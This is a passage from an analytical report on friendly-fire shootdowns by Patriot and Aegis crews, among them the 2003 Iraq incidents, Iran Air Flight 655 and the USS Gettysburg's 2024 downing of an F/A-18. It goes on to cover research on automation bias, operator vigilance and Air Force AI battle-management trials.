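Hawley argues more generally that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode. If a soldier presses the button every time the computer recommends a shot, the result is the same as if the computer had fired by itself. His team's 2006 report defines "positive human control" as requiring decisions based on conscious problem solving, which excludes uncritical agreement with the system.

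Measuring the share of wrong recommendations a crew stops would test Hawley's claim. If the strictest reading of the claim is right, an undertrained crew should stop almost none.

In the Tornado shootdown, the Patriot crew accepted the computer's classification and fired, apparently with time left. The crew's only known check was the IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which could not have exposed the mistake.

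The F/A-18 case fits less well, because the system was in automatic mode. The tactical director seems to have misunderstood what his order would do; he did not approve a bad recommendation out of excessive trust. Better training might have prevented this, but so might a clearer display of the mode at the command center or a rule about the wording of such orders.

Riggs reports other events that count against the strict version of the claim. On the night of White's death, the computer reclassified the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crew of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, had orders to launch but waited and examined the flight data, and the pilot returned safely. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missile tracks at once. Its officers had lost contact with the command center and had authority to fire, but they did not trust the system and held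 fire.

These crews went through the same Army training, so training alone cannot explain why one battery fired and another did not. The battery to the south was farther from the apparent danger and had more time. The crew that ignored the 15 tracks had learned from a deadly shootdown the day before that the system could be wrong. Riggs also reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If crews had simply passed the computer's recommendations to the launchers, there would probably have been more than two mistaken shootdowns.

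This counterevidence is weaker than it looks. Riggs relies on unnamed sources for the events of those two days. Some false tracks would not have led to a shot, because the computer did not classify them as threats to a defended place. After the Tornado shootdown, many launchers were on standby, so they could not have fired even if the crews had trusted every track. The near miss that Riggs describes at the operations center ended when a contractor intervened, not when the soldiers spotted the error.

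A weaker version of Hawley's claim is more defensible. Undertrained crews are unreliable at catching mistakes, especially when time is short and the display looks convincing. They can still refuse a shot if they have time, extra information or a recent reason for doubt. A commander who cannot count on any of these should plan as if the system will fire on every track it classifies as a threat.

In 2017 Hawley went beyond his earlier claim, writing that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous system. He called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. If he is right, the problem also affects well-trained crews, and more training can reduce it but not eliminate it. He still recommends more training, along with more decision leverage points in the automatic mode.

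### What the military changed

The military's quickest remedy was to take the decision to fire away from the Patriot crews. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defense, unless its controllers specifically authorized it. Hawley thinks that this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request authorization. Patriot did not fire again in that war, but there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at either. The rule's success in preventing further shootdowns is therefore little evidence of whether it would have let a real missile through.

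The Army also replaced the standby arrangement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, that requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. Using it would probably have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, because readying the launchers would no longer have been enough to fire. It might not have saved the Tornado, since the Patriot crew in that case appears to have chosen to launch.

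A larger change was the Fire Coordination Center, a new team in the battalion command post modeled loosely on the Combat Information Center of an Aegis ship. Previously, the decision to fire lay mostly with two people in a battery's van and a small crew at battalion. The Army hoped a larger team with more information would make better decisions, and planned to let it control the shots if the idea worked.

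It had to show that the team understood the air picture better and could still act in time. The F/A-18 case is a reason for caution, because the battalion command center confirmed the mistake. Adding people helps only if some of them have other information, such as radio contact with the aircraft or the planned routes of returning flights.

The Army tested the new center together with Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a major software upgrade meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006 and warned before the test that soldiers were completing the scheduled training events without reaching the required skill level.

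During the test, the unit again made friendly-fire mistakes. Hawley calls these mistakes, and conditions that could lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, "all-too-frequent", but he gives no count. The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded Patriot demanded more of its operators than the current training standard prepared them for. According to Hawley, the request to release the software still mostly left out the problems with the crews.

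The soldiers were poorly prepared for both the new software and the new command center, so the test cannot show whether the software or the command center was at fault. A well-trained unit might have done better with the same equipment. The test does show that a software upgrade and a new team were not enough by themselves. Testers normally get only one chance to see a new system in realistic use, so a training problem can spoil the evidence about everything else.

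Hawley's team next worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate better training. Expert operators coached soldiers from a working Patriot unit through deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat difficult tasks and receive feedback on each attempt. Hawley reports good results on the team's criteria, which included the soldiers' performance and their opinion of the program, but he gives no figures for mistaken shots. The Army later let units acquire the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part.

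By 2017, Hawley wrote, the Army had come to accept that Patriot could be wrong and had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. Instructors taught soldiers how to query the system about its classifications. But courses were not much longer than before, and routine transfers still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Research suggests that reaching even a competent level in such a job takes several years of full-time work.

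J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said of a later Patriot test that operating the system required more expertise than Army training provided, much as the evaluators of PDB-6 had concluded. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when a test departed from its script and operators faced situations they had never practiced.

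The British remedies were more limited and easier to check. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command asked for a two-way IFF check between each aircraft and a controller after takeoff, and for a cockpit warning that would work for every kind of IFF failure. With either measure, ZG710's crew could have learned that their transponder had failed in time to follow the procedures for flying without it. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for aircraft and repairs to Mode 4. These measures reduce the number of friendly aircraft that a Patriot crew might mistake for missiles, so they help even if the crew trusts the computer completely.

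## Aegis crews that fired on friendly and civilian aircraft

The Army modeled its new command team for Patriot on the Combat Information Center of an Aegis ship, but crews in those centers have also fired on the wrong aircraft. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 the people on watch aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg did not know that the ship had faulty equipment. They mistook two American fighters for cruise missiles, fired at both and destroyed one.

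### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, where American warships were protecting merchant ships during the Iran-Iraq War. Its captain, Will Rogers, had reason to worry about aircraft. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors by firing two missiles into the frigate USS Stark, whose crew never shot back. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. An Iranian patrol plane was flying to the west and might have been guiding an attack.

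Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, could compare the crew's memories with the ship's own recordings of its radar and consoles. The main events, in Iranian time, were these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:13 | The Vincennes opens fire on the gunboats. |
| 10:17 | Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, takes off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picks it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. |
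| About 10:19 | The ship starts sending radio warnings to the aircraft. |
| About 10:21 | Rogers, who has heard that the track is an F-14, tells his superiors that he will fire if it comes within 20 nautical miles. |
| 10:24:05 | The aircraft is well inside that distance. Rogers turns the key that enables the missiles. |
| 10:24:22 | Two missiles launch, with the aircraft about 10 nautical miles away. |
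| 10:24:43 | They hit it at a height of 13,500 feet. |

The recordings show an ordinary airline flight. The aircraft stayed inside its assigned airway and climbed the whole way, from takeoff until the missiles struck. The crew gave the captain a very different description in the last minute or so:

| | What the system recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
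| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots, increasing |
| IFF reply | Mode 3, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode 2, which only military aircraft use, with a code the crew linked to F-14s |

The IFF error arose because the sailor in charge of identification read replies by placing a marker called a range gate over a patch of sky, and the gate did not follow the aircraft. He set it near Bandar Abbas just after takeoff and left it there for about a minute and a half while the airliner flew on toward the ship. The code on his display seems to have been a genuine reply from a military aircraft at the airfield, probably on the ground.

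He also looked for the flight in the airline schedule but did not find it. The airliner was running late, and the half-hour difference between Iranian time and the ship's clocks may have confused him further.

No one has explained as convincingly why the Vincennes crew reported that the airliner was descending. Track numbers may be part of the explanation. The Vincennes first assigned the airliner the number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, assigned it 4131. The data link between the ships matched the two tracks and kept 4131. The network soon reused 4474 for an American naval aircraft about 110 miles away, which was descending. Later analysts have suggested that someone aboard the Vincennes looked up 4474 and read out the wrong plane's altitude and speed. The published record does not seem to settle whether this happened.

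The displays made the mistake harder to notice. The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, which appeared as a number on a small readout. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read the number, wait and read it again. Flight 655 gained about 1,800 feet a minute on average, so two readings 30 seconds apart would have differed by about 900 feet. The check was simple, but the crew was also fighting the gunboats, and the ship was turning so hard that loose objects fell in the Combat Information Center.

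### What the captain knew

Rogers had just under four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Five pieces of information most influenced his decision. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield the Iranian military used, was heading toward his ship, and did not answer warnings. It was also reported to have sent a military code and to be descending.

The first three were true, but they were as consistent with an airliner on its way to Dubai as with a fighter. The ships had sent most of their warnings on a military distress frequency that airliners did not monitor. The other two, the code and the descent, made the track look like an attacking fighter, but both were wrong. Someone in the room called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this.

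Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, partly because F-14s were not thought to be very dangerous to ships. As far as the record shows, his view did not reach Rogers before the launch.

Rogers's recent experience also suggested a military aircraft. By the investigation's count, American ships in the region had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shootdown, and only two of those aircraft were airliners. But these figures were a poor guide because ships challenged only aircraft that already seemed doubtful, which left out the many airliners that crossed the Gulf without trouble.

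Fogarty's report attributed the crew's errors largely to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously bend new information to fit what they already expect. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis on the case by Dotterway, an Air Force captain, concluded that stress had mattered less than the original diagnosis suggested. The explanations call for different remedies. Practice under pressure might help if fear distorted the crew's reading of the numbers, but if someone accurately read out another aircraft's data, the better remedy is a system that does not reuse a track number while people may still be using it.

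Fogarty found that the Aegis equipment had worked as designed. He also judged that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used and the short time he had. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. The published report did not disclose that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, a fact that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, acknowledged in 1992. This omission is a reason to treat the report's account of the gunboat fight with caution, but it has less bearing on the radar recordings, which are evidence against the crew. Fogarty recommended better displays of height, and the Navy later funded research into decision aids for crews in the same position.

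### The Gettysburg's faulty equipment

In late 2024 the Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian air power research center, the ship had deployed with known faults in IFF, Link 16 and Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), the Navy's radar-sharing network. All three could have shown that a returning jet was friendly. Each aircraft reports its own position and identity over Link 16, for example.

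TWZ quotes watchstanders who said that old IFF replies stayed on the screen, that replies in the current encrypted mode (Mode 5) did not appear, and that IFF data failed to match the tracks in CEC. According to CAPSS, the watch officer's log records an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. A crew that logs a fault that often may come to treat it as routine.

The faults also made a missing IFF reply weaker evidence that a track was hostile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten friendly jets and two enemy missiles approach a ship. If IFF works and a friendly jet fails to answer 1 percent of the time, the ship can expect two silent missiles and 0.1 silent jets, so a silent track is a missile about 95 percent of the time. If the ship's equipment loses half of all replies, the ship can expect five silent jets, and a silent track is a missile only about 29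 percent of the time. An operator who believes the equipment is working will still act as if the figure were 95 percent.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Combat Information Center changed shifts as the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. The investigators also found that the crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

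The Navy's published findings describe a fault in matching IFF data to CEC that night, not a complete outage. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an opinion piece written before the Navy released its report, says that CEC was down and that a working system would have ruled out the shootdown. The findings do not support that much certainty about what would have happened.

### How the jets became missiles

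The Truman's aircraft had just carried out their first strikes on Yemen, which the Gettysburg had no part in planning. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes investigators who found that members of the watch team did not understand the operation's timing or the plan for the jets' return. The carrier's air wing had written an air defense briefing, but it had not been fully approved and did not reach every unit involved.

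Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9. The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a U.S. official as saying that the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. There were also reports of more drones in the air. Because the group had just faced real cruise missiles, the Gettysburg's crew was expecting more.

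Some of the Gettysburg's watchstanders also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, which made it reasonable to treat anything still flying toward the ships as an enemy. Two F/A-18s were still approaching the carrier to land, and the ship's system showed both as "unknown". The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) describes a long-standing rule of naval air defense that an aircraft must prove it is friendly. An aircraft could do so and still appear unknown on the Gettysburg, because the ship might fail to display its identification reply.

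The first missile launched at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on December 21 (December 22 in the Red Sea). It was aimed at a jet that had been refueling other aircraft. The two people aboard saw the missile climb, thought it was chasing a drone, and then saw it turn toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers picked them up.

A minute later a second aircraft came in to land, and the ship fired at it too. The jet's pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

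Around the time of the first shot, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly tracks, shown in blue, where others had reported an enemy cruise missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain, a duty officer, gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

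Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. A hold-fire order within a minute of the first launch could have spared the second jet's crew from having to escape.

It is unclear whether anyone eventually stopped the second missile. AP reported that the ship did so shortly before impact, and The Washington Times wrote that the missile "deactivated". The aircrew said that its motor burned out and that it exploded in the water after passing them. Published quotations from the investigation describe a missile that kept following the jet until it ran out of power, which makes it seem less likely that the ship stopped it. If the ship did stop it, the crew's veto partly worked after the launch.

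### The finding on the captain, and the operating mode

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. The announcement does not mention the captain's decision.

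The report itself is harsher. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* and several other accounts quote its description of the decision to engage as "neither reasonable nor prudent". TWZ has "neither responsible nor prudent", but the first version is probably correct, since so many reporters copied it independently. The difference hardly affects the finding. The investigators also wrote that the decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain.

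That is a stricter test than the one Fogarty applied in 1988, when he judged Rogers by the information Rogers had used, much of which was false. The Vincennes investigation might have ended differently under the Gettysburg report's standard, because the correct height and IFF reply were available aboard the ship. The newer test gives captains a reason to ask for information nobody has offered them, but it is demanding, because they have only seconds or minutes to find out what the rest of the crew knows.

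Hodges left his command in January 2025. According to *Five minutes of chaos*, the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour. Officials declined to say whom they had punished.

No public account names the Aegis mode that the Gettysburg was using. The known facts fit manual control or Auto SM, in which the crew orders each shot, better than the automatic Auto-Special, though the redactions leave room for doubt. The investigators refer to the captain's "decision to engage", and the crew targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

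### Training and repairs

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group it was defending on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The cruiser and the carrier were apart for nearly 60 percent of their time at sea, and the cruiser rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea only a few days before the shootdown. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two because it was short of oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea. A strike group official told investigators that there had been no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

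The crew's limited opportunity to work with the air wing affected identification as well as teamwork. A crew that regularly works with an air wing learns how its jets return, how many are usually still airborne at a given hour and whom to call when unsure about one. That knowledge does not depend on IFF or Link 16, and it was probably the best protection the jets had left that night.

A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems turned up "across the board" on Aegis ships, not only on the Gettysburg. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies and has begun 15 training initiatives. The software repairs should reduce the number of friendly aircraft that appear as unknown, but a new watch team may still not know when the equipment has failed again. A display showing how recently the ship received a valid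 reply from any aircraft might do more to correct a false belief that IFF is working.

### One wrong picture in each room

Aboard the Vincennes, the crew's spoken reports misstated data that the ship's systems had recorded correctly. Aboard the Gettysburg, the screens left out information that would have identified the jets. Each captain approved a shot based on a single description that the crew shared, and most of the people who could have objected were getting their information from the same screens and voice circuits. Someone aboard the Vincennes did call out that the track might be an airliner.

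A larger team adds limited safety when everyone relies on the same evidence. Suppose the evidence is good enough to reveal a mistake only one time in five, and that when it is, each person has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing. One person would then catch 6 percent of mistakes, four people 15 percent, and ten people 19 percent. No team relying on that evidence could catch more than 20 percent, however large it was.

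One observer outside the room, with separate evidence and the same 30 percent chance of noticing, would raise the four-person figure to about 41 percent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits both incidents. Useful evidence existed outside each room, in the judgment of the Sides's captain in one case and on a display where the strike group's lawyer saw friendly tracks in the other. The Gettysburg's watch also had contrary evidence. The report, as quoted by The Washington Times, refers to "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly, and the investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had the information and the time to prevent the incident.

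Getting the outside evidence to the person who approves the shot is the difficult part. A ship that sought a second opinion on every track would lose many seconds against real missiles. A practical rule might require the check only for slower tracks, or for unknown tracks following the carrier's landing path. Both jets would have met the second condition.

### Is the Navy's practice safer than the Army's?

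If Kahn and colleagues are right that the Navy relied on its crews' judgment while the Army relied on the machine, Aegis crews should make fewer mistakes like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

There is a good case for this view. An Aegis crew can restrict automatic fire to narrow conditions, so fewer shots are fired without someone considering the specific track. Several qualified sailors work on identification, and the captain responsible for the shot is aboard and can talk to them. Neither Aegis crew started automatic fire by accident, as the Patriot battalion seems to have done when it ordered its launchers to ready. No Aegis ship is publicly known to have shot down a friendly aircraft between 1988 and 2024, although Aegis ships fired few missiles in combat for most of that period.

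The two incidents are evidence against it because they happened in the part of the process the Navy relies on. The Vincennes had an experienced captain, a full watch team and a system that was recording correct data, but the team still gave the captain a false description. On the Gettysburg, investigators found that people failed to question the decision and relied too much on the ship's technology. AP summarized the report's criticism as sailors being poorly trained and overly reliant on technology, which could equally describe the Patriot crews of 2003.

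The Gettysburg had missed joint training and tolerated broken equipment, so it is partly fair to defend the Navy by saying the ship departed from good Navy practice. The same defense is available to the Army, whose official modes and procedures also assumed trained operators. If the Navy's method is safe because of the crew's judgment, it becomes unsafe when a long deployment or a shortage of oilers leaves the crew unprepared. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote in signing off on the report that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group.

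The spread of the IFF fault is better evidence for the Navy's practice. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting, and the same kind of fault affected Aegis ships generally, but only one of them is publicly known to have fired on friendly jets. Other crews may have caught mistakes their equipment made more likely, by calling a pilot or waiting a few seconds. Their faults may also have been milder than the Gettysburg's, or fewer friendly aircraft may have flown near them at the wrong moment.

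### The Red Sea count

In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said that ships in the Red Sea fight had fired about 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles since late 2023, along with about 20 missiles of two other types and 160 rounds from five-inch guns. If those roughly 220 missiles include the two that the Gettysburg fired at friendly jets, about 0.9 percent were aimed at friendly aircraft.

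The 2003 figure for Patriot counts engagements, and one engagement can use more than one missile. If the ships usually fired two missiles at each target, 220 missiles correspond to about 110 engagements. Two of those, or 1.8 percent, were against friendly jets, compared with 18 percent for Patriot.

The Navy's figure looks ten times better than Patriot's, but the entire difference could be due to the Navy having more enemy targets. If Patriot had made its two mistakes while engaging 108 enemy targets instead of nine, its share would also have been 2 in 110. Patriot made those mistakes over about 41,000 friendly flights, so the Navy's error rate per flight was lower only if more than 41,000 friendly flights came within reach of its ships during those 15 months.

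No total for these flights is public. Several carriers took turns in the region, and one carrier's aircraft fly thousands of missions in a deployment, so the total could plausibly be above or below 41,000. Many of those flights would never have come near a ship under attack, just as many coalition flights over Iraq never came near a Patriot battery.

The Red Sea sample is also smaller than it appears, because the Gettysburg's two shots came a minute apart and had the same cause, which makes them closer to one event than to two. If such events occur independently, a single one is compatible with a true average anywhere from one in forty campaigns of this size to more than five per campaign. *Five minutes of chaos* mentions a chart in the investigation that shows more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces. The chart counts attacks, not American shots, so it cannot replace McLane's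 figures as the denominator.

Mistakes that caused no damage may be missing from the count. Business Insider reports that a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 drone in February 2024, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The public learned of the Gettysburg's second shot, and of the third jet its crew had targeted, months after learning of the first shot.

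## Experiments on how people review automated engagement advice

The shootdowns by Patriot and Aegis crews can't show how often people catch a bad recommendation, because there are too few of them and nobody counted the bad recommendations that crews rejected. In a laboratory, researchers can plant wrong advice at a known rate and record how often people follow it.

### Choosing which unit should engage which enemy

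*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) is probably the experiment closest to approving a weapon-target pairing. Eighteen participants picked the most dangerous enemy on a simulated battlefield and chose a friendly unit to engage it. They worked under time pressure while doing a second task.

The computer helped in one of four ways. Information support organized the data a person needed to choose an engagement. Three kinds of decision support recommended engagements, in forms ranging from a list of possible pairings to a single best choice. The advice was correct either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

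People were faster with reliable support than with none. When the aid that was right 80 percent of the time made a mistake, accuracy fell more with any of the three kinds of decision support than with information support. With the aid that was right 60 percent of the time, the drop in accuracy did not depend on the kind of support. People apparently checked recommendations less when the aid was right more often.

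An invented example shows how this can cancel out the benefit of a better aid. Overall accuracy is

$$C = r \times a + (1-r) \times w$$

where *r* is the share of advice that is correct, *a* is how often people choose well when the advice is correct, and *w* is how often they choose well when it is wrong. Suppose people choose well 95 percent of the time with correct advice. If they trust the 80-percent aid and recover from only 60 percent of its errors, their overall accuracy is 88 percent. If they distrust the 60-percent aid and recover from 80 percent of its errors, their accuracy is 89 percent.

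A wrong recommendation can do more harm than wrong information because it lets a person skip work that might reveal the error. Someone who gets a wrong distance still has to compare the units, and may notice that the number does not fit the map. To find the error in a finished recommendation, that person has to doubt it, collect the data and work out an alternative before time runs out.

The label "hostile" on an air defense screen is formally information, but it works much like a recommendation because crews are trained to fire at hostile tracks. A wrong label may therefore do as much harm as wrong advice.

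The experiment covers only part of an air defense operator's decision. The participants already knew which units were enemies, so they could choose a poor pairing but not a friendly target. They also made the choice themselves, with the computer at most suggesting an action. That is step four on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at step five and its automatic mode at step six.

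Imperfect automation can impair professionals' performance too. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) tested air traffic controllers, who detected conflicts between aircraft sooner and more often with a reliable aid than without one. With an imperfect aid, their performance dropped significantly. The controllers felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect, so they had noticed its weakness, but their performance still dropped.

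### Time pressure and workload

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, applied the idea of automation bias to weapons in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that once a computer offers a solution, people tend to ignore contrary information or stop looking for it, and that time pressure makes this worse. She therefore advised against high levels of automation in military command, where conditions change and no aid is perfectly reliable. The paper mainly reviews accidents and other researchers' experiments, so it explains how the bias could arise in weapon control but does not measure it there.

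*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) describes an experiment in which Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets. They managed 12 about as well as 8, but did worse with 16. Their performance also fell when they were busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

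By that measure, the earlier time budget for missile defense is optimistic, because an operator who makes four 8-second approvals in 39 seconds is busy 82 percent of the time. The 70 percent figure comes from a slower and longer task, and people may be able to work harder for half a minute. But a commander who plans for four approvals leaves the operator little time to recheck a doubtful track.

### Better displays for ship crews

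After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the Navy funded a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. The program produced an experimental display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. It plotted the history of a track's height and range, so an officer could quickly see whether an aircraft was climbing. It also listed the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat.

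*Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports a simulator test of the display in which eight experienced command teams worked through four difficult coastal scenarios. With the new display alongside the usual ones, the teams needed fewer conversations to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical tracks early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

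The experiment is good evidence that the display helped officers understand what was around the ship. It is weaker evidence that the display would have saved the airliner, because taking more defensive actions against real threats is different from holding fire on a harmless aircraft, and eight teams are a small sample for measuring a rare mistake. The display would have addressed the Vincennes crew's error because the ship's data was correct. Aboard the Gettysburg, IFF replies were missing, and a list of evidence might have included the missing reply as a reason to suspect the jet.

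### Patriot operators as supervisors

Research on Patriot crews since the 2003 shootdowns has relied more on reviews, interviews and observation than on experiments. A 2005 review by Hawley and colleagues identified two main problems with supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and steps in when needed. Operators lose track of the situation, and they lose the skills they would need to take over. Hawley and colleagues drew largely on evidence from other fields, and they wrote that the supervisor's job in air defense was not well understood.

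Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019). The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, the highest score. Failing to keep track of which mode the system was in averaged 4.3, trouble identifying tracks 3.8 and automation bias 3.0. Only "double-hatting", in which one person manages the system's settings and also controls its fire, scored lower, at 2.8.

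The low score for automation bias seems to conflict with Hawley's explanation of the 2003 shootdowns, which ends in automation bias. The way the problems were categorized may account for part of the difference. A soldier who does not know when Patriot misclassifies aircraft has little reason to question it, so the top-ranked problem could cause automation bias. Operators also have trouble seeing the bias in themselves, because they usually believe a wrong recommendation is right when they accept it.

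The scores for automation bias ranged from 1 to 8. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on Patriot, worried about it more than other soldiers did. The researchers suspected that knowing the system better makes people more aware of the danger, but their groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison. The operators they interviewed averaged 2.9 years of Patriot experience, and the trainers averaged 13.

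These are opinions about what could go wrong, and the interviews do not show how often a Patriot crew accepts a false track. The researchers proposed seven training measures at the end but did not test whether they reduce such errors.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

During the Second World War, radar operators on long watches missed signals they would have noticed at the start. Norman Mackworth (1948) reproduced the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double-length jump. Their detection rate fell by 10 to 15 percent within about half an hour, then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

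Rarity causes people to miss targets even in short sessions. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. Those whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those whose automation alternated between more and less reliable periods. People who only had to monitor detected failures well. An air defense operator also answers the radio, reports to headquarters and follows other tracks, so the job resembles the multitask condition more closely.

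Suppose an operator reviews 20 recommendations per watch. If the computer is wrong one time in ten, the operator sees two errors per watch and stays suspicious. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, the operator sees one error every 50 watches and may have stopped checking by then.

Improving the computer is still worthwhile. If the operator catches 90 percent of the poor computer's errors and none of the good one's, bad approvals fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000. The danger is that the good computer can suddenly become a poor one, for instance when two Patriot radars interfere with each other. The operator then faces many errors with habits formed during months of correct advice.

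When a reliable aid first fails, it can give wrong advice or none at all. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. An air defense crew shows automation bias when it approves a shot at a mislabeled jet, and complacency when it misses a drone because the computer dropped its track. Checking every recommendation helps only with wrong advice, because when the computer recommends nothing, the crew has nothing to check.

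### The Air Force's battle-management trials

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force began a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies had two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The second trial, in July 2025, came closest to the air defense decision of which weapon to pair with which target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes the trial's task as "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for an identified target.

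In an Air Force experiment, the organizers compared crews working alone with crews using AI tools, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The tools read each tasking as it arrived and produced a ranked list of weapons. The scenario was an air attack rather than the defense of a base, but the available weapons included Army THAAD batteries and Navy destroyers.

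These are the main published results of the series:

| Trial | What the software did | Reported speed or output | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Helped solve operational problems | Twice as many problems handled, three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes for people | Errors similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid |
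| DASH 3, September 2025 | Proposed courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identified objects, matched capabilities and proposed courses of action | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figures yet |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions against targets and courses of action | No figures yet | No figures yet |

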